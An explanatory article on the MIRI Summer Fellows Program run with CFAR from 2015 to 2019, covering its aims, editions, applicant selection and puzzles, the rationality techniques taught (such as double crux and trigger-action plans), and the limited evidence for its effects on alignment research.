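# The MIRI Summer Fellows Program: rationality training combined with AI alignment research

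## What the program was and why MIRI and CFAR started it

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a free residential course for people who might go on to do technical AI alignment research. Two nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran it once a year from 2015 to 2019, for two to three weeks each time. Participants took CFAR's classes in thinking techniques, followed a short course in MIRI's research problems, and then spent several days attempting research alongside MIRI staff. The organizers called it the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2017 and 2018, but MIRI (2019) counted those years in the same series when it announced the "fifth annual" program.

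### The two organizations and their subjects

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, the notice for the 2018 program, defined it as making systems that reliably do what their users want, even after they become much more capable than those users at a broad range of tasks.

MIRI, in Berkeley, worked on the mathematical side of this problem. Its main research in 2015 was on agent foundations, the study of how an idealized agent should reason and make decisions. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, listed three groups of open problems in his review of the year. "High reliability" concerns whether an agent's reasoning is sound, "error tolerance" concerns whether operators can still correct an agent after a design mistake, and "value specification" concerns how to tell a machine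 what people care about.

Logical uncertainty is one of the reliability problems. A machine that has not finished a calculation does not know the answer, even though the answer follows from things it already knows, and the problem is to decide what probabilities it should assign in the meantime. Suppose A is the claim that a certain computation outputs 3, and B the claim that it outputs 7. A and B cannot both be true, so a sensible reasoner keeps P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 even before it knows whether either is true. It should also learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it expects 8s and 3s equally often, with or without a proof. Bourgon reported that MIRI had found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but that the two approaches seemed incompatible.

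Much of the difficulty in such a problem lies in stating it properly. MIRI came to use the word "deconfusion" for this kind of work, which means making a muddled question clear enough to reason about. The agenda itself went through a restatement. In 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant reorganized agent foundations into four problems, which he and his colleague Abram Demski later presented as aspects of "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it cannot model all of that world or stand outside it. (MIRI's interests have moved since. The institute's 2026 fellowship, as described in *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*, is about AI governance.)

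CFAR taught what it called applied rationality, which meant practised techniques for forming more accurate beliefs, making better decisions and following through on them. Its standard product, the mainline workshop, lasted about four days and was for a general audience. CFAR had grown out of MIRI's concerns. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* (Rice and Naik) quotes a *New York Times* account in which Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to do something about how badly people reasoned about AI risk. A week-long "minicamp" followed that year, and the organization took its present name in 2012. In its impact report, CFAR (2017) described its founding vision as training people in rationality and having some of them work on the world's most important problems.

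The two organizations were therefore closely connected well before MIRI became a client of CFAR, so their praise for each other deserves less weight.

### What each wanted from the other

MIRI wanted more researchers. In *An Astounding Year*, a July 2015 post published one week into the first program, MIRI recalled that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier. MIRI's research team had three people.

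By then, outside interest had grown much stronger. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and in January 2015 the newly formed Future of Life Institute brought leading AI academics, industry researchers and safety organizations together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. MIRI had expected objections there but reported a quick consensus that serious challenges lay ahead. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, of which MIRI received about $300,000. MIRI had anticipated some of this momentum and began "gearing up for growth". It scheduled six summer workshops to introduce researchers to its open problems and worked with CFAR to create the fellows program.

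Money was also a constraint, but a looser one. MIRI could already afford one more researcher, possibly two, while keeping a year of expenses in reserve, and its summer fundraiser brought in another $631,957 from 263 donors, as Soares (2015) announced. Nate Soares, the executive director, later told CFAR (2017), for case studies of its alumni, that if any one of the researchers who joined MIRI between 2013 and 2016 had not done so, the institute would most likely have had a smaller team instead of finding someone else. If he was right, even an expensive way of finding one or two more people could be worthwhile.

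CFAR's reasons were different. By the end of 2014, it had workshops that participants liked and some evidence that they benefited, but it had not shown that any of this mattered to the world at large. CFAR wrote in its December 2015 review that its central goal for the year had been a "minimum strategic product", meaning a program that could sometimes improve people's thinking and competence enough that they took up work on an important task short of talent. Training alignment researchers for MIRI fitted that description better than anything CFAR had planned for itself.

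CFAR mostly dropped its other declared goals to run the program, and its evaluation of its own work suffered. When the program began, CFAR had no measure of its effects that it was willing to use routinely. It had built a before-and-after measure of participants' "strategic usefulness" but found it too unwieldy and too awkward between people. By December, CFAR had not checked whether it had met two of its remaining goals for the year.

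In 2015, MIRI contracted CFAR to develop the curriculum and run the course, paying it $85,000 and covering the program's expenses. CFAR's basic operating costs averaged $40,000 a month that year, so the fee equaled about two months of those costs. CFAR held only four mainline workshops in 2015, down from nine in 2014, partly to leave room for other programs.

### The 2015 launch

Salamon publicly announced the first program on 28 April 2015, according to Rice and Naik, ten weeks before it opened on 7 July. At that point, CFAR planned to go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. Salamon called the program a last-minute idea and wrote that the organizers had considered waiting a year but decided it was better to get started.

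Salamon explained the timing by saying that AI risk had become respectable to discuss, and that nobody could have planned such a program a year earlier. One reader doubted this, arguing that most of the people likely to apply had been interested in AI risk long before it went mainstream. Salamon replied that strong mathematicians who would previously have been harder to interest were now applying. She added that CFAR, which presented itself to a wide public as a teacher of clear thinking, could now run a program for MIRI with less damage to that image.

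CFAR had a general audience, and before 2015 an open association with MIRI's cause might have put some of those people off.

Other readers complained that ten weeks' notice was too short for most people to free up three weeks of summer, and one suspected that the better candidates would have other plans. Salamon replied that the number and quality of applications looked good, and she soon confirmed that the program would go ahead. CFAR prepared by holding two small trial workshops at its office. One applied the style of reasoning in the Sequences, a long series of essays by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to daily life and hard problems, and the other applied it to analyzing AI risk.

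### The five editions

The organizers' announcements and reviews leave gaps, which the table marks with a dash.

| Year | Name | Dates | Length | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 7–26 July | three weeks | San Francisco Bay Area | at least 14 sought |
| 2016 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | announced for 19 June–3 July | 16 days, as later reported | — | 14 attended |
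| 2017 | AI Summer Fellows Program | September | — | — | — |
| 2018 | AI Summer Fellows Program | 27 June–14 July | 18 days | San Francisco Bay Area | 20–24 planned |
| 2019 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 9–24 August | 16 days | Bodega Bay, California | — |

MIRI's posts differ slightly on the length of the 2016 program. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) gives dates that span 15 days, counting both ends, while *2016 summer program recap* (2016) lists 16 days "in June" and 14 attendees. MIRI had advertised the 2016 program as smaller and more focused than the first, which suggests that more than 14 people came in 2015, unless "smaller" referred only to the shorter stay.

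The 2017 program is dated to September because CFAR (2017) remarked in its retrospective for the year that the program had been its focus for nearly the whole month, though some of that time may have gone into preparation. For 2018, the organizers advertised an 18-day program on one site, while CFAR's *AI Summer Fellows Program* describes a "two week" program with the same dates. The figure of 20 to 24 participants comes from a plan made before the event, so actual attendance may have differed.

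CFAR ran the 2015 and 2016 programs at MIRI's request. By CFAR's account, MIRI no longer needed CFAR to run the program in 2017, but CFAR went ahead because it wanted practice in helping people tackle AI risk and because working with mathematicians and programmers kept giving it new ideas. MIRI listed the 2017 program among its own activities for the year, as something it "ran" with CFAR. Both accounts can be true if CFAR was keener on the program than MIRI was. CFAR did not explain why MIRI's need had passed. One possible reason is that MIRI had started new research projects that involved more programming, which it found much easier to hire for than agent foundations.

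By this time CFAR had turned openly toward AI risk, and the program had become one of several free "special programs" that it ran alongside its paid workshops. Michaud (2017) explained in *CFAR 2017 Fundraiser* that such programs mostly had to be free to attract high-caliber participants regardless of their ability to pay. Salamon told prospective donors in the same season that the number of free programs CFAR could run rose roughly in line with donations. The program, which had started as paid work for MIRI, was now also part of CFAR's own appeal to donors.

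### What the organizers said they were teaching

From the start, the organizers promised to "boost participants as far as possible in four skills". The two fullest descriptions of these skills date from 2018 and 2019.

| 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| CFAR's applied rationality techniques, from both its introductory and its alumni workshops | Understanding what drives one's own thinking, so as to allow for biases and blind spots |
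| Epistemic rationality (the skill of forming true beliefs) applied to the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky problems | Epistemic rationality, especially deconfusion: noticing gaps in an argument and asking why one thinks one knows something |
| Technical forecasting in AI, and possible alignment interventions | Knowing the research landscape: the leading figures' disagreements, the open questions, and how to evaluate proposals |
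| Technical alignment research, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory | "Generative research skill": finding good questions, making progress on them and sharing the results |

MIRI's 2019 announcement described the four items on its list as "overlapping areas". The new label matters little, because CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) still calls the same four items skills.

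The contents changed between 2018 and 2019. Each item on the 2018 list pointed to existing material, such as the CFAR workshops, the Sequences, Bostrom's book and three named topics from MIRI's agenda. The 2019 list describes what participants should be able to do by the end. In place of the three named topics, participants were to learn why different questions seem pressing under different assumptions, and to judge other people's alignment plans as well as MIRI's. They were also now expected to make their progress available to others "through talks, papers, and models". Neither organization gave a reason for the change, but it followed MIRI's reframing of agent foundations, and MIRI told applicants in 2019 that the program was meant more for people interested in the problems of embedded agency.

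The program's description was rewritten between 2018 and 2019, but participants were still expected to pay attention to how they were thinking while they did research. In 2018 they were to do research "while reflecting on the cognitive habits involved", and in 2019 they were to do it without losing track of their own metacognition.

### The idea behind the combination

That element reflects the program's central idea, that training in how to think makes people better at research on questions that are not yet well defined. A student in an established field has textbooks, supervisors and referees to catch mistakes, but alignment in 2015 had only a handful of full-time researchers and an agenda less than a year old. Someone who mistook a suggestive word for an explanation might go on for months before anyone noticed, so the habit of checking one's own reasoning should have been more useful there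 than in an established field.

CFAR believed that the two subjects overlapped. In its 2017 retrospective, it described both organizations as trying to understand what rationality is, CFAR by watching people and MIRI by building mathematical models of agents. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, noticed a parallel when the two staffs met that November. MIRI was asking how far a superintelligent system should get its way when it disagrees with its makers. Several CFAR techniques dealt with whether a person should keep an old commitment after learning more, which is also a question about how tightly to bind a better-informed agent. The parallel does not show that practicing these techniques helps anyone with MIRI's mathematical work, and a CFAR staff member wrote in the retrospective that they had "little sense" of how much MIRI had gained from the meeting.

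Soares was more confident, calling the 2015 program "a resounding success" because many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research and because it led directly to several hires. CFAR published his assessment in a fundraising post, and Soares ran the organization that had paid for the program. He later attributed 5–10% of MIRI's research output to gains in personal effectiveness that its staff got from CFAR, an estimate that covers all their dealings with CFAR, not just the summer program.

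The program may also have led to hires simply because two or three weeks of working together would help any employer choose well, whether or not the classes had changed how anyone thought. MIRI advertised the 2016 edition partly as a research retreat where its staff and potential collaborators could get to know each other. When Bourgon reported the job offers that followed the summer of 2015, he credited the fellows program together with MIRI's six research workshops. Separate figures might have allowed a rough comparison, since the workshops also introduced newcomers to the open problems.

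## How participants were recruited and selected

Participants were already an unusual group when they arrived, partly because of where MIRI and CFAR recruited them. Salamon announced the 2015 program on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality where many readers already knew Yudkowsky's essays, and asked readers to forward the post to anyone they thought should come. In 2016 MIRI invited applications on its blog. By 2019 the two organizations were advertising on their websites, on LessWrong, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

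Most readers of these sites had probably already seen the arguments about AI risk. MIRI mentioned in its 2016 post that the previous year's program had led to "multiple new hires", which gave people who wanted to work there a reason to apply.

### The steps of admission

In 2015 applicants first spent about two minutes signing up for an admissions interview through CFAR's website. Salamon did not say in her post whether CFAR or MIRI staff would conduct the interview. By 2018 applicants first filled out a short form, due by 20 April, and a MIRI staff member then interviewed the finalists.

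The 2018 process ran late. On 25 April, five days after the deadline, the organizers were still accepting applications. One applicant commented on CFAR and MIRI's LessWrong notice to ask for an answer by 14 May. Another replied that nobody in a chat group with many applicants seemed to have heard anything yet, and that someone at MIRI had blamed the delay on the difficulty of coordinating several decision makers. The organizers marked applications as closed on 8 June, 19 days before the program opened.

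MIRI started recruiting earlier the next year. It posted its call on 10 March, five months before the program, and closed applications on 31 March (MIRI 2019). Staff then interviewed finalists once or twice over Skype. According to an update that MIRI added to its LessWrong listing in May, the interviews ran from 1 to 17 April, and applicants learned whether they had been accepted, rejected or waitlisted before the end of that month. A few interviews may have run later, since MIRI wrote on its blog on 23 April that they were still under way. The deadline was again somewhat flexible. When a latecomer found the form still open and asked whether it was worth applying, MIRI replied that it had the application and would probably be in touch soon.

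### What MIRI asked applicants in 2019

MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* is the most detailed evidence of what the organizers wanted to know about applicants. MIRI told them it wanted an overall sense of each of them "as a person and as a thinker". It required a short account of their technical background and a promise to attend the whole program. Questions about how they reasoned were optional, but MIRI said that more answers would make it easier to get a feel for someone.

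MIRI asked applicants to describe a time when they had been wrong. It also asked them to name a technical claim they disagreed with or found poorly justified, and to sketch an objection to it. It suggested nine researchers who might have published such a claim, including Yudkowsky and Garrabrant from its own staff and outside researchers such as Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at UC Berkeley. MIRI was evidently not screening for agreement with its own views, but a good answer required some knowledge of these researchers' writing. So did the next question, which was to explain embedded agency to a bright middle schooler.

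There were also two puzzles. In the first, a large bag holds two small bags that look the same. One contains two red marbles, and the other contains three blue marbles and one red. The applicant takes out a small bag and draws a red marble from it, without learning how many marbles were inside. The applicant then has to find the probability that a second marble from the same small bag is also red.

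The tempting answer is 1/2, because there were two bags to choose from. But the all-red bag always yields a red marble, while the mixed bag does so only a quarter of the time, so the red marble is evidence for the all-red bag:

P(all-red bag | red marble) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 4/5

The next marble is certain to be red if this is the all-red bag and blue if it is not, so the answer is 4/5. It is also wrong to answer 2/3 on the grounds that two of the three red marbles were in the all-red bag. The three were not equally likely to be drawn, because the one in the mixed bag was there with three blue marbles.

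The other puzzle has a less tidy solution. In a spatially infinite universe, infinitely many beings flip a coin. Infinitely many see heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see the coin land on its side. This doesn't mean a coin has a 1/3 chance of landing on its side, because infinite groups do not have to be equal shares of the whole. For example, infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by 1,000 and infinitely many are not, but that doesn't make half of them divisible by 1,000. It is harder to say what should replace the argument. One can count the flips in larger and larger regions and see where the proportion settles, but with infinitely many flips the result may depend on the order of counting.

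This is close to anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence and situation. In 2018 CFAR and MIRI had offered to teach participants to reason about anthropics "without getting lost in words". An applicant who handled the coin puzzle well therefore already had some of that skill.

At the end of the application form, MIRI asked permission to share applicants' names and email addresses with two organizations that might be hiring: the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford. MIRI did not limit this offer to the people it admitted, so an unsuccessful application could still have led to a job.

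### Who the organizers wanted, and on what terms

The organizers said in 2015 that they would look for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but they set no formal prerequisites. They expected people with very different levels of experience, including with CFAR's methods and the Sequences, to teach each other and split into separate groups when that made sense. They welcomed applicants from any country.

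MIRI described the 2019 program as a retreat for "mathematicians and programmers" with a serious interest in technical progress on alignment. People drawn to mathematics were better suited to it than to AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a five-day workshop with more computer science, run by the same two organizations.

The best description of the participants is from 2016, when MIRI wrote that the 14 who attended ranged "from startup founders to undergraduates to assistant professors". MIRI did not say how many of each there were. Assistant professors have had years more research training than undergraduates, so even a good course would have affected the two groups differently.

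MIRI charged no fee, and in 2016 and 2019 it also provided food and lodging. The organizers helped some people with travel. In 2015 they offered partial or full travel scholarships to those in exceptional financial need, and in 2019 MIRI asked all applicants whether they expected to need help. CFAR required participants in 2019 to stay on site in Bodega Bay, "largely undistracted", with no major appointments in other cities and no large academic or professional deadlines just afterwards. A student on summer vacation could keep two weeks free like this more easily than someone with a job or small children.

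### How selective it was

MIRI gave application figures for two of the five years. It received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so it had places for 40 percent of applicants in 2017 and less than 18 percent in 2018.

These percentages are not admission rates, because organizers may admit more people than they have room for, expecting some to decline, or may leave places empty. The six interns on MIRI's ten-week research internship also attended in 2018. MIRI did not say whether they took some of the 30 places, but they may have, since the organizers had planned for 20 to 24 participants, and six more than 24 is 30. If so, and if the interns were not among the 170 applicants, there were 24 places for those applicants, enough for about 14 percent of them.

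MIRI did not report how many people it interviewed, so it is hard to tell which stage eliminated the most applicants. For comparison, *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* records about 300 applications, about 50 interviews and 27 fellows, which means the written stage eliminated about five in six applicants and about half of those interviewed became fellows. MIRI may likewise have rejected more people on the basis of their forms than after interviews. But the FHI fellowship was remote, lasted six weeks and was mostly about subjects other than technical AI safety, so the two selection processes may have had little in common.

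### Late notice and machine learning experience

When people complained about the short notice in 2015, Salamon answered that applications looked good. This was reassuring about the people who had applied, but it could not show who was missing, because strong candidates with other plans for July would not have applied.

One reader argued that the same program on the same dates would have been strictly better if the organizers had thought of it sooner. The reader allowed that they might have been short of ideas rather than resources, or acting on something they could not have known earlier. An organizer conceded that they had planned too little in advance but defended being willing to try promising things in a hurry. The 2011 minicamp, which led to CFAR, had also been organized in a hurry.

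The organizers seem to have taken the complaint seriously, at least in part, as they gave about twelve weeks' notice in 2016 and five months' in 2019. The slow decisions of 2018 probably caused some of the same trouble again, because an applicant still waiting for an answer in May cannot easily turn down a summer job.

Open Philanthropy had a different worry, that CFAR would mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning. It saw some danger of this in 2016, when it explained a grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years. It wanted more people with that experience to work on the risks of advanced AI, and was "highly uncertain" how valuable people without it would be. The concern was about CFAR's work in general, and Open Philanthropy thought the fellows program in particular had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI.

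CFAR staff reviewed this explanation before publication, but Open Philanthropy did not print a reply from them. The obvious reply is that MIRI's research required little machine learning. Someone working on logical uncertainty needs logic and probability theory more than practice in training neural networks, so a program recruiting for that work had good reason to look for mathematicians. This reply is less convincing to people who expect less from agent foundations, and a funder who thought the important problems lay in machine learning would still have wanted different participants.

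One reader said they would have been interested in attending the 2018 program if it had not coincided with three major AI and machine learning conferences (ICML, IJCAI and AAMAS). The organizers replied that academic schedules and staff availability had limited their choice of dates, and that they would take the conference calendar into account the following year.

### Why success afterwards is weak evidence for the training

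A program that picks promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 170 people apply for 30 places and that 17 of them would become alignment researchers whether or not they attended. The interviewers are good judges and admit 12 of those 17. If the classes have no effect, 12 of the 30 participants (40 percent) will become alignment researchers, compared with 5 of the 140 rejected applicants (less than 4 percent). Participants would be about eleven times as likely to enter the field, entirely because of how they were selected.

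The gap between the two groups has two components:

observed difference = counterfactual effect + selection effect

The counterfactual effect is how much better the participants did than they would have done without the program. The selection effect is how much better they would have done than the rejected applicants even without the program. In the example, the counterfactual effect is zero, so the selection effect accounts for the whole gap of 36 percentage points.

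MIRI's report on 2018 shows how hard it is to separate them in practice. MIRI thought that year's program had done better than earlier ones at exploring alignment problems in depth and starting collaborations. But it also described the applicants as extremely strong and the program as more mathematical than the year before, and the group included six people working for MIRI that summer. Any of these differences could have produced the better results.

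Job offers from MIRI are especially difficult to interpret. MIRI staff interviewed the finalists in at least 2018 and 2019, so a later offer to a participant from those years would partly repeat a judgment MIRI had made at admission. MIRI also had ways to spot talent outside the fellows program. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), Garrabrant was one of two people who received offers as a result of its 2015 summer events. MIRI could have recognized his ability without the fellows program, because he had proposed a conjecture about counterfactual reasoning at the first of that year's research workshops and worked for MIRI as a research associate before joining full-time in December.

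Selection can also hide a real benefit of training, since people who already reason well have less room to improve. Whether the results came from selection or training may not have mattered much to MIRI as an employer, because a good researcher is useful either way. It matters more to anyone thinking of copying the program, because if selection explains most of the results, a probing application form, an interview and a few days of joint research might find the same people without two weeks of classes.

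Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have helped to settle this. There were probably plenty of these applicants in 2018, when the program received more than 170 applications, and MIRI had a waitlist in 2019. Neither MIRI nor CFAR reported what became of the people they turned away.

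## The rationality training: techniques and evidence

Two participants from 2015 have named the techniques they used. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at UC Berkeley and a MIRI research associate, told CFAR that double crux, trigger-action plans, urge propagation and goal factoring had made him better at research. Garrabrant mentioned internal double crux.

People can work through all of these procedures on paper, alone or in pairs. CFAR set out the steps in a handbook, written mostly by Sabien, that grew out of its workshop worksheets. The online edition, *CFAR Handbook*, comes with a warning that it is a "historical artifact" of about 2017, so the 2015 classes may have differed in detail. In Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021), CFAR also cautioned that it did not know what happened when people tried the techniques from the text alone. It guessed that the text alone usually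 had little effect, just as reading about how to swing a tennis racket probably does little to improve anyone's tennis.

CFAR rated its confidence in each class on a five-level scale, from "preliminary/tentative" for new and largely untested ideas to "established and confirmed" for methods that research had repeatedly supported.

### Double crux, with an example

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree and both want to know who is right. A crux is a belief that supports a conclusion so strongly that a person who gave up the belief might give up the conclusion too. A double crux is a claim that one person believes and the other disbelieves, and that could change either person's mind about the original question.

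Sabien lists five steps in *Double Crux*. Two people find a disagreement, restate it in concrete terms, look for a double crux, check the crux by imagining it settled, and repeat the process with the narrower question.

Suppose two researchers, Lena and Omar, have three months to work together. Lena wants to study the theory of logical uncertainty, and Omar wants to run experiments on neural networks. They start by arguing over whether theory is "more important", which gives them nothing to check. So they restate the question as a choice between spending the three months proving theorems about an ideal reasoner and spending them training small networks to estimate whether statements in arithmetic are true.

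Each of them then writes down reasons. Omar's first is that people will probably build advanced AI out of neural networks. This is a crux for him, since he would have little interest in the experiments if he didn't believe it. But Lena already agrees with it and still prefers theory, so it can't be a double crux. Lena's first reason is that few other people work on logical uncertainty. Omar agrees, but this doesn't change his preference. Further down, Lena writes that we can learn about real reasoners from theorems about ideal ones. Omar writes nearly the opposite, that ideal reasoners need so much computing time that theorems about them are irrelevant to any machine that could exist.

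This looks promising, so they test it. Lena imagines learning that the theorems fail as soon as computing time is limited, and finds that she would lose interest in her plan. Omar imagines learning that the theorems still hold, and notices that he is still reluctant. When he asks himself why, he realizes he doubts that he and Lena could prove anything in three months. Lena shows him a partial result she already has, and his reluctance goes away. They can now agree to do theory if the theorems hold when computing time is limited, and to run the experiments if they don't.

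The claim is still too broad to check, so Lena and Omar go through the steps again and settle on one case. An ideal reasoner never gives two incompatible claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. They ask whether a reasoner with a fixed amount of computing power at least comes close. They can spend a week looking for a proof or a counterexample, after agreeing what each would mean for the rest of their time.

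In Sabien's view, a pair has succeeded once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original question. Some arithmetic shows why this is progress. Let T be the claim that theory is the better plan, and S the claim that the theorems survive. Each person's confidence in T is

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S)

Suppose both would be 90 percent confident in theory if S were true and 20 percent confident if it were false. Lena thinks S is 80 percent likely, and Omar thinks it is 20 percent likely:

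Lena: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Omar: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

Their 42-percentage-point disagreement about the plan comes entirely from their disagreement about S. It would disappear if they found out whether S was true.

In many disagreements, though, people have a dozen modest reasons for their views, none of them decisive. If S raised both researchers' confidence in theory only from 45 to 55 percent, their different opinions of S would explain just 6 percentage points of any gap between them (0.6 × 0.1), and settling S would leave the rest. Two people who expect to find one decisive claim may also wrongly convince themselves that they have found it.

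Dan, a CFAR staff member, expected double crux to be especially useful for questions such as what two startup cofounders should focus on. Choosing a research direction is similar, since both people have to act on the answer. But the method depends on how much the two people know. A reader of Sabien's text complained that some people who practiced double crux had tried to settle a question much like whether a surgeon was operating correctly, without learning any surgery. The reader thought they should have been reading about the subject instead of searching their own beliefs for something to test.

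CFAR rated double crux "preliminary/tentative". Sabien wrote that it had met with some early success but that nobody had studied it formally.

### Goal factoring, trigger-action plans and internal double crux

Goal factoring is a way of deciding whether to keep doing something. *Goal Factoring* gives these steps:

1. Choose an action, such as a frequent or costly one.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including that the action is the best option after all.
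3. List the goals that the action serves.
4. Brainstorm other ways to meet each goal, then combine them into a plan.
5. Imagine carrying out the plan, and look for anything it leaves out.

Valentine Smith, a cofounder of CFAR, applied this to the grading he did as a teacher. He listed what grading was for, including feedback for his students, a measure of his own teaching, and motivation. Then he asked himself whether he would press a magic button that achieved all of this without grading. He hesitated, concluded that his list was incomplete, and added to it. He deliberately brainstormed without restraint (one idea was to assign grades at random) and noticed that his students were also waiting too long to find out how they had done. Eventually he had them grade themselves during the test by answering a problem in black pen, then correcting it in red while he projected the solution.

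A researcher could ask the same questions about a paper that has become a chore to write. CFAR rated goal factoring "anecdotally strong". It used this label for classes that had little or no formal research behind them but that it had refined using participants' feedback.

A trigger-action plan links something a person wants to do to a moment that will come up anyway. *Trigger-Action Planning* describes four steps: choose a goal, identify a trigger, decide on an action to follow it, and rehearse the link between them, preferably ten times. Someone who wants more exercise might choose the feel of the door handle at work as the trigger, and looking at the stairs as the action. CFAR used to suggest taking the stairs as the action, but when it followed up with participants, they had often learned to feel guilty in the elevator instead. In mathematics, the trigger might be writing "clearly" in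 a proof, and the action looking at that step again.

Of the techniques that the two alumni named, this one has by far the best evidence, and CFAR gave it the top rating. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. A meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants found that they improved results by an average of 0.65 standard deviations over comparison groups. If results were normally distributed, the average person who made such a plan would do better than about 74 percent of those who did not. But these plans help people do what they already intend to do, so they are less obviously useful to someone who does not yet know which question to work on.

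Internal double crux applies the idea of double crux to conflicting motives within one person. One of Sabien's examples is someone who believes they should go running but would rather watch Netflix. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find an internal disagreement, often a feeling that one should be doing something else.
2. Pick two sides and give them fair names, such as "I deserve rest" instead of "I'm lazy".
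3. Let the more impatient side explain itself and say what the other side is missing, then check which parts ring true from the other side and let it reply.
4. Keep alternating until each side has taken in the other's reasons, then imagine the resolution and look for remaining objections.

The person may change the plan, or keep it and no longer mind it. People who dislike treating their motives as characters can instead imagine holding each view in turn. CFAR rated this technique "preliminary/tentative" as well.

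Urge propagation was an earlier version of internal double crux. *Internal Double Crux* gives "propagating urges" as the technique's former name. It aimed to make the dull steps toward a goal as attractive as the goal itself, so that people did not have to force themselves to take them. The handbook has no separate class on urge propagation.

Garrabrant used internal double crux for research rather than motivation, and told CFAR that it had helped him find a new way to conceptualize a research question. This is plausible because a mathematician can believe that a question is well posed while feeling that something about it is wrong, and the procedure would make them take that feeling seriously.

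### Why such techniques might help with research

CFAR's case for teaching these techniques to researchers rests on tacit knowledge, the kind people use but can't easily put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Sabien gives the example of an experienced mathematician who can usually tell which ideas are worth pursuing but can't explain how. Anyone with the training can check a proof, but choosing what to try to prove depends largely on intuition. If people can learn to examine their intuitions, they should choose better questions and find it easier to explain them to colleagues.

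Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's research agenda on machine learning, said that when she was stuck on a research question, she sometimes used Focusing, an introspection technique that CFAR took from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. She would ask herself why she thought something was possible, then explore the thoughts and intuitions that came up. She said this often got her unstuck.

CFAR staff defended the idea in a public question session in December 2019, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. Adam Scholl, a staff member, said that CFAR's work was more about helping to create scientists than doing science, and that this sometimes meant borrowing tools from unscientific fields. One reader approvingly described this as using such tools to "debug scientists".

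Scholl's first example came from philosophy. At AIRCS workshops he often met people who were confused about whether it meant anything to call a goal "good". He would point to a nearby tree and describe it in several ways, including as a member of a biological category and as an arrangement of particles. It makes no sense to ask whether a tree is strong without saying whether "strong" means unlikely to fall over or having strong molecular bonds. In the same way, a goal can be good by society's standards, by a person's present preferences, or by the preferences they would have after more thought. Scholl found that this conversation often cleared up the confusion, though engineers regularly objected that it sounded like philosophy.

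His other example was circling, a group practice in which people talk about what they are feeling in the moment. CFAR had spent a lot of time on it, which made many rationalists nervous. Scholl explained that many promising people around CFAR seemed bad at sensing what others were feeling in conversation. He thought this could hold research back, because early intuitions, such as which line of inquiry feels exciting, often seem to be stored "sub-verbally". He admitted that CFAR had also employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that felt unhealthy to him.

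Scholl was replying to Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong and thought CFAR was neglecting explicit reasoning. Pace had the impression that at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events had not read the Sequences and felt no need to turn their ideas into something others could build on. He expected many of them to keep discovering valuable things about themselves but still have nothing to add to shared knowledge five years later. He recalled that one of CFAR's cofounders had seemed confused when someone asked for outside evidence that a mental technique had changed his life. A listener can't tell which techniques work from people saying they feel much better, even if they are sincere.

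Salamon called it her favorite question of the session so far and agreed with much of it. She wanted CFAR to encourage "piecewise-checkable" ideas, which others could test one part at a time, and said that it already intended to move in that direction. But she said this was hard to teach to people who came to solve their own problems, because the benefits went mostly to the group and took a long time to appear. She also thought it was less useful in a field as young as AI safety, where progress often came from "shower thoughts" and slowly following hunches. Part of CFAR's main aim was to educate people who would later produce explicit knowledge themselves. She said that a good number of AI safety scientists did so and gave CFAR some of the credit.

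Pace was not satisfied, and pointed out that MIRI had alternated between working privately and explaining itself, and that he judged its progress largely by what it wrote. He said that if CFAR never explained itself, it would look from the outside like most other groups that had tried to understand their own minds and had largely lost touch with reality. He added that making ideas checkable by other people is often one of the main ways to find out for oneself whether they are true.

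Salamon's point about young fields is a good reason to be patient with a mathematician's hunch, but a weaker one for patience with the claim that CFAR's training improves such hunches, because that claim was already clear enough to test. CFAR could have asked researchers before and after training to predict which of several ideas would work out, and compared their accuracy, though the answers might have taken years. Pace's complaint about the audience probably applies less to the summer program, which advertised on LessWrong and taught people to apply the reasoning in the Sequences to AI.

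### The estimates of productivity

The numbers that come closest to measuring an effect on research are guesses by people at MIRI. Soares, for example, attributed 5–10% of MIRI's research output to CFAR's influence on staff. MIRI had six research fellows when CFAR published the figure in January 2017, so it amounts to the work of 0.3 to 0.6 researchers. Soares also said double crux had helped MIRI's researchers collaborate.

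Taylor guessed that CFAR had made her roughly 15–20% more productive. She attended a mainline workshop in January 2015, not the summer program, and her figure includes the benefits of alumni events and the alumni network. She thought CFAR had helped her notice and fix motivation problems, work out what she actually thought, and recognize what she was afraid of.

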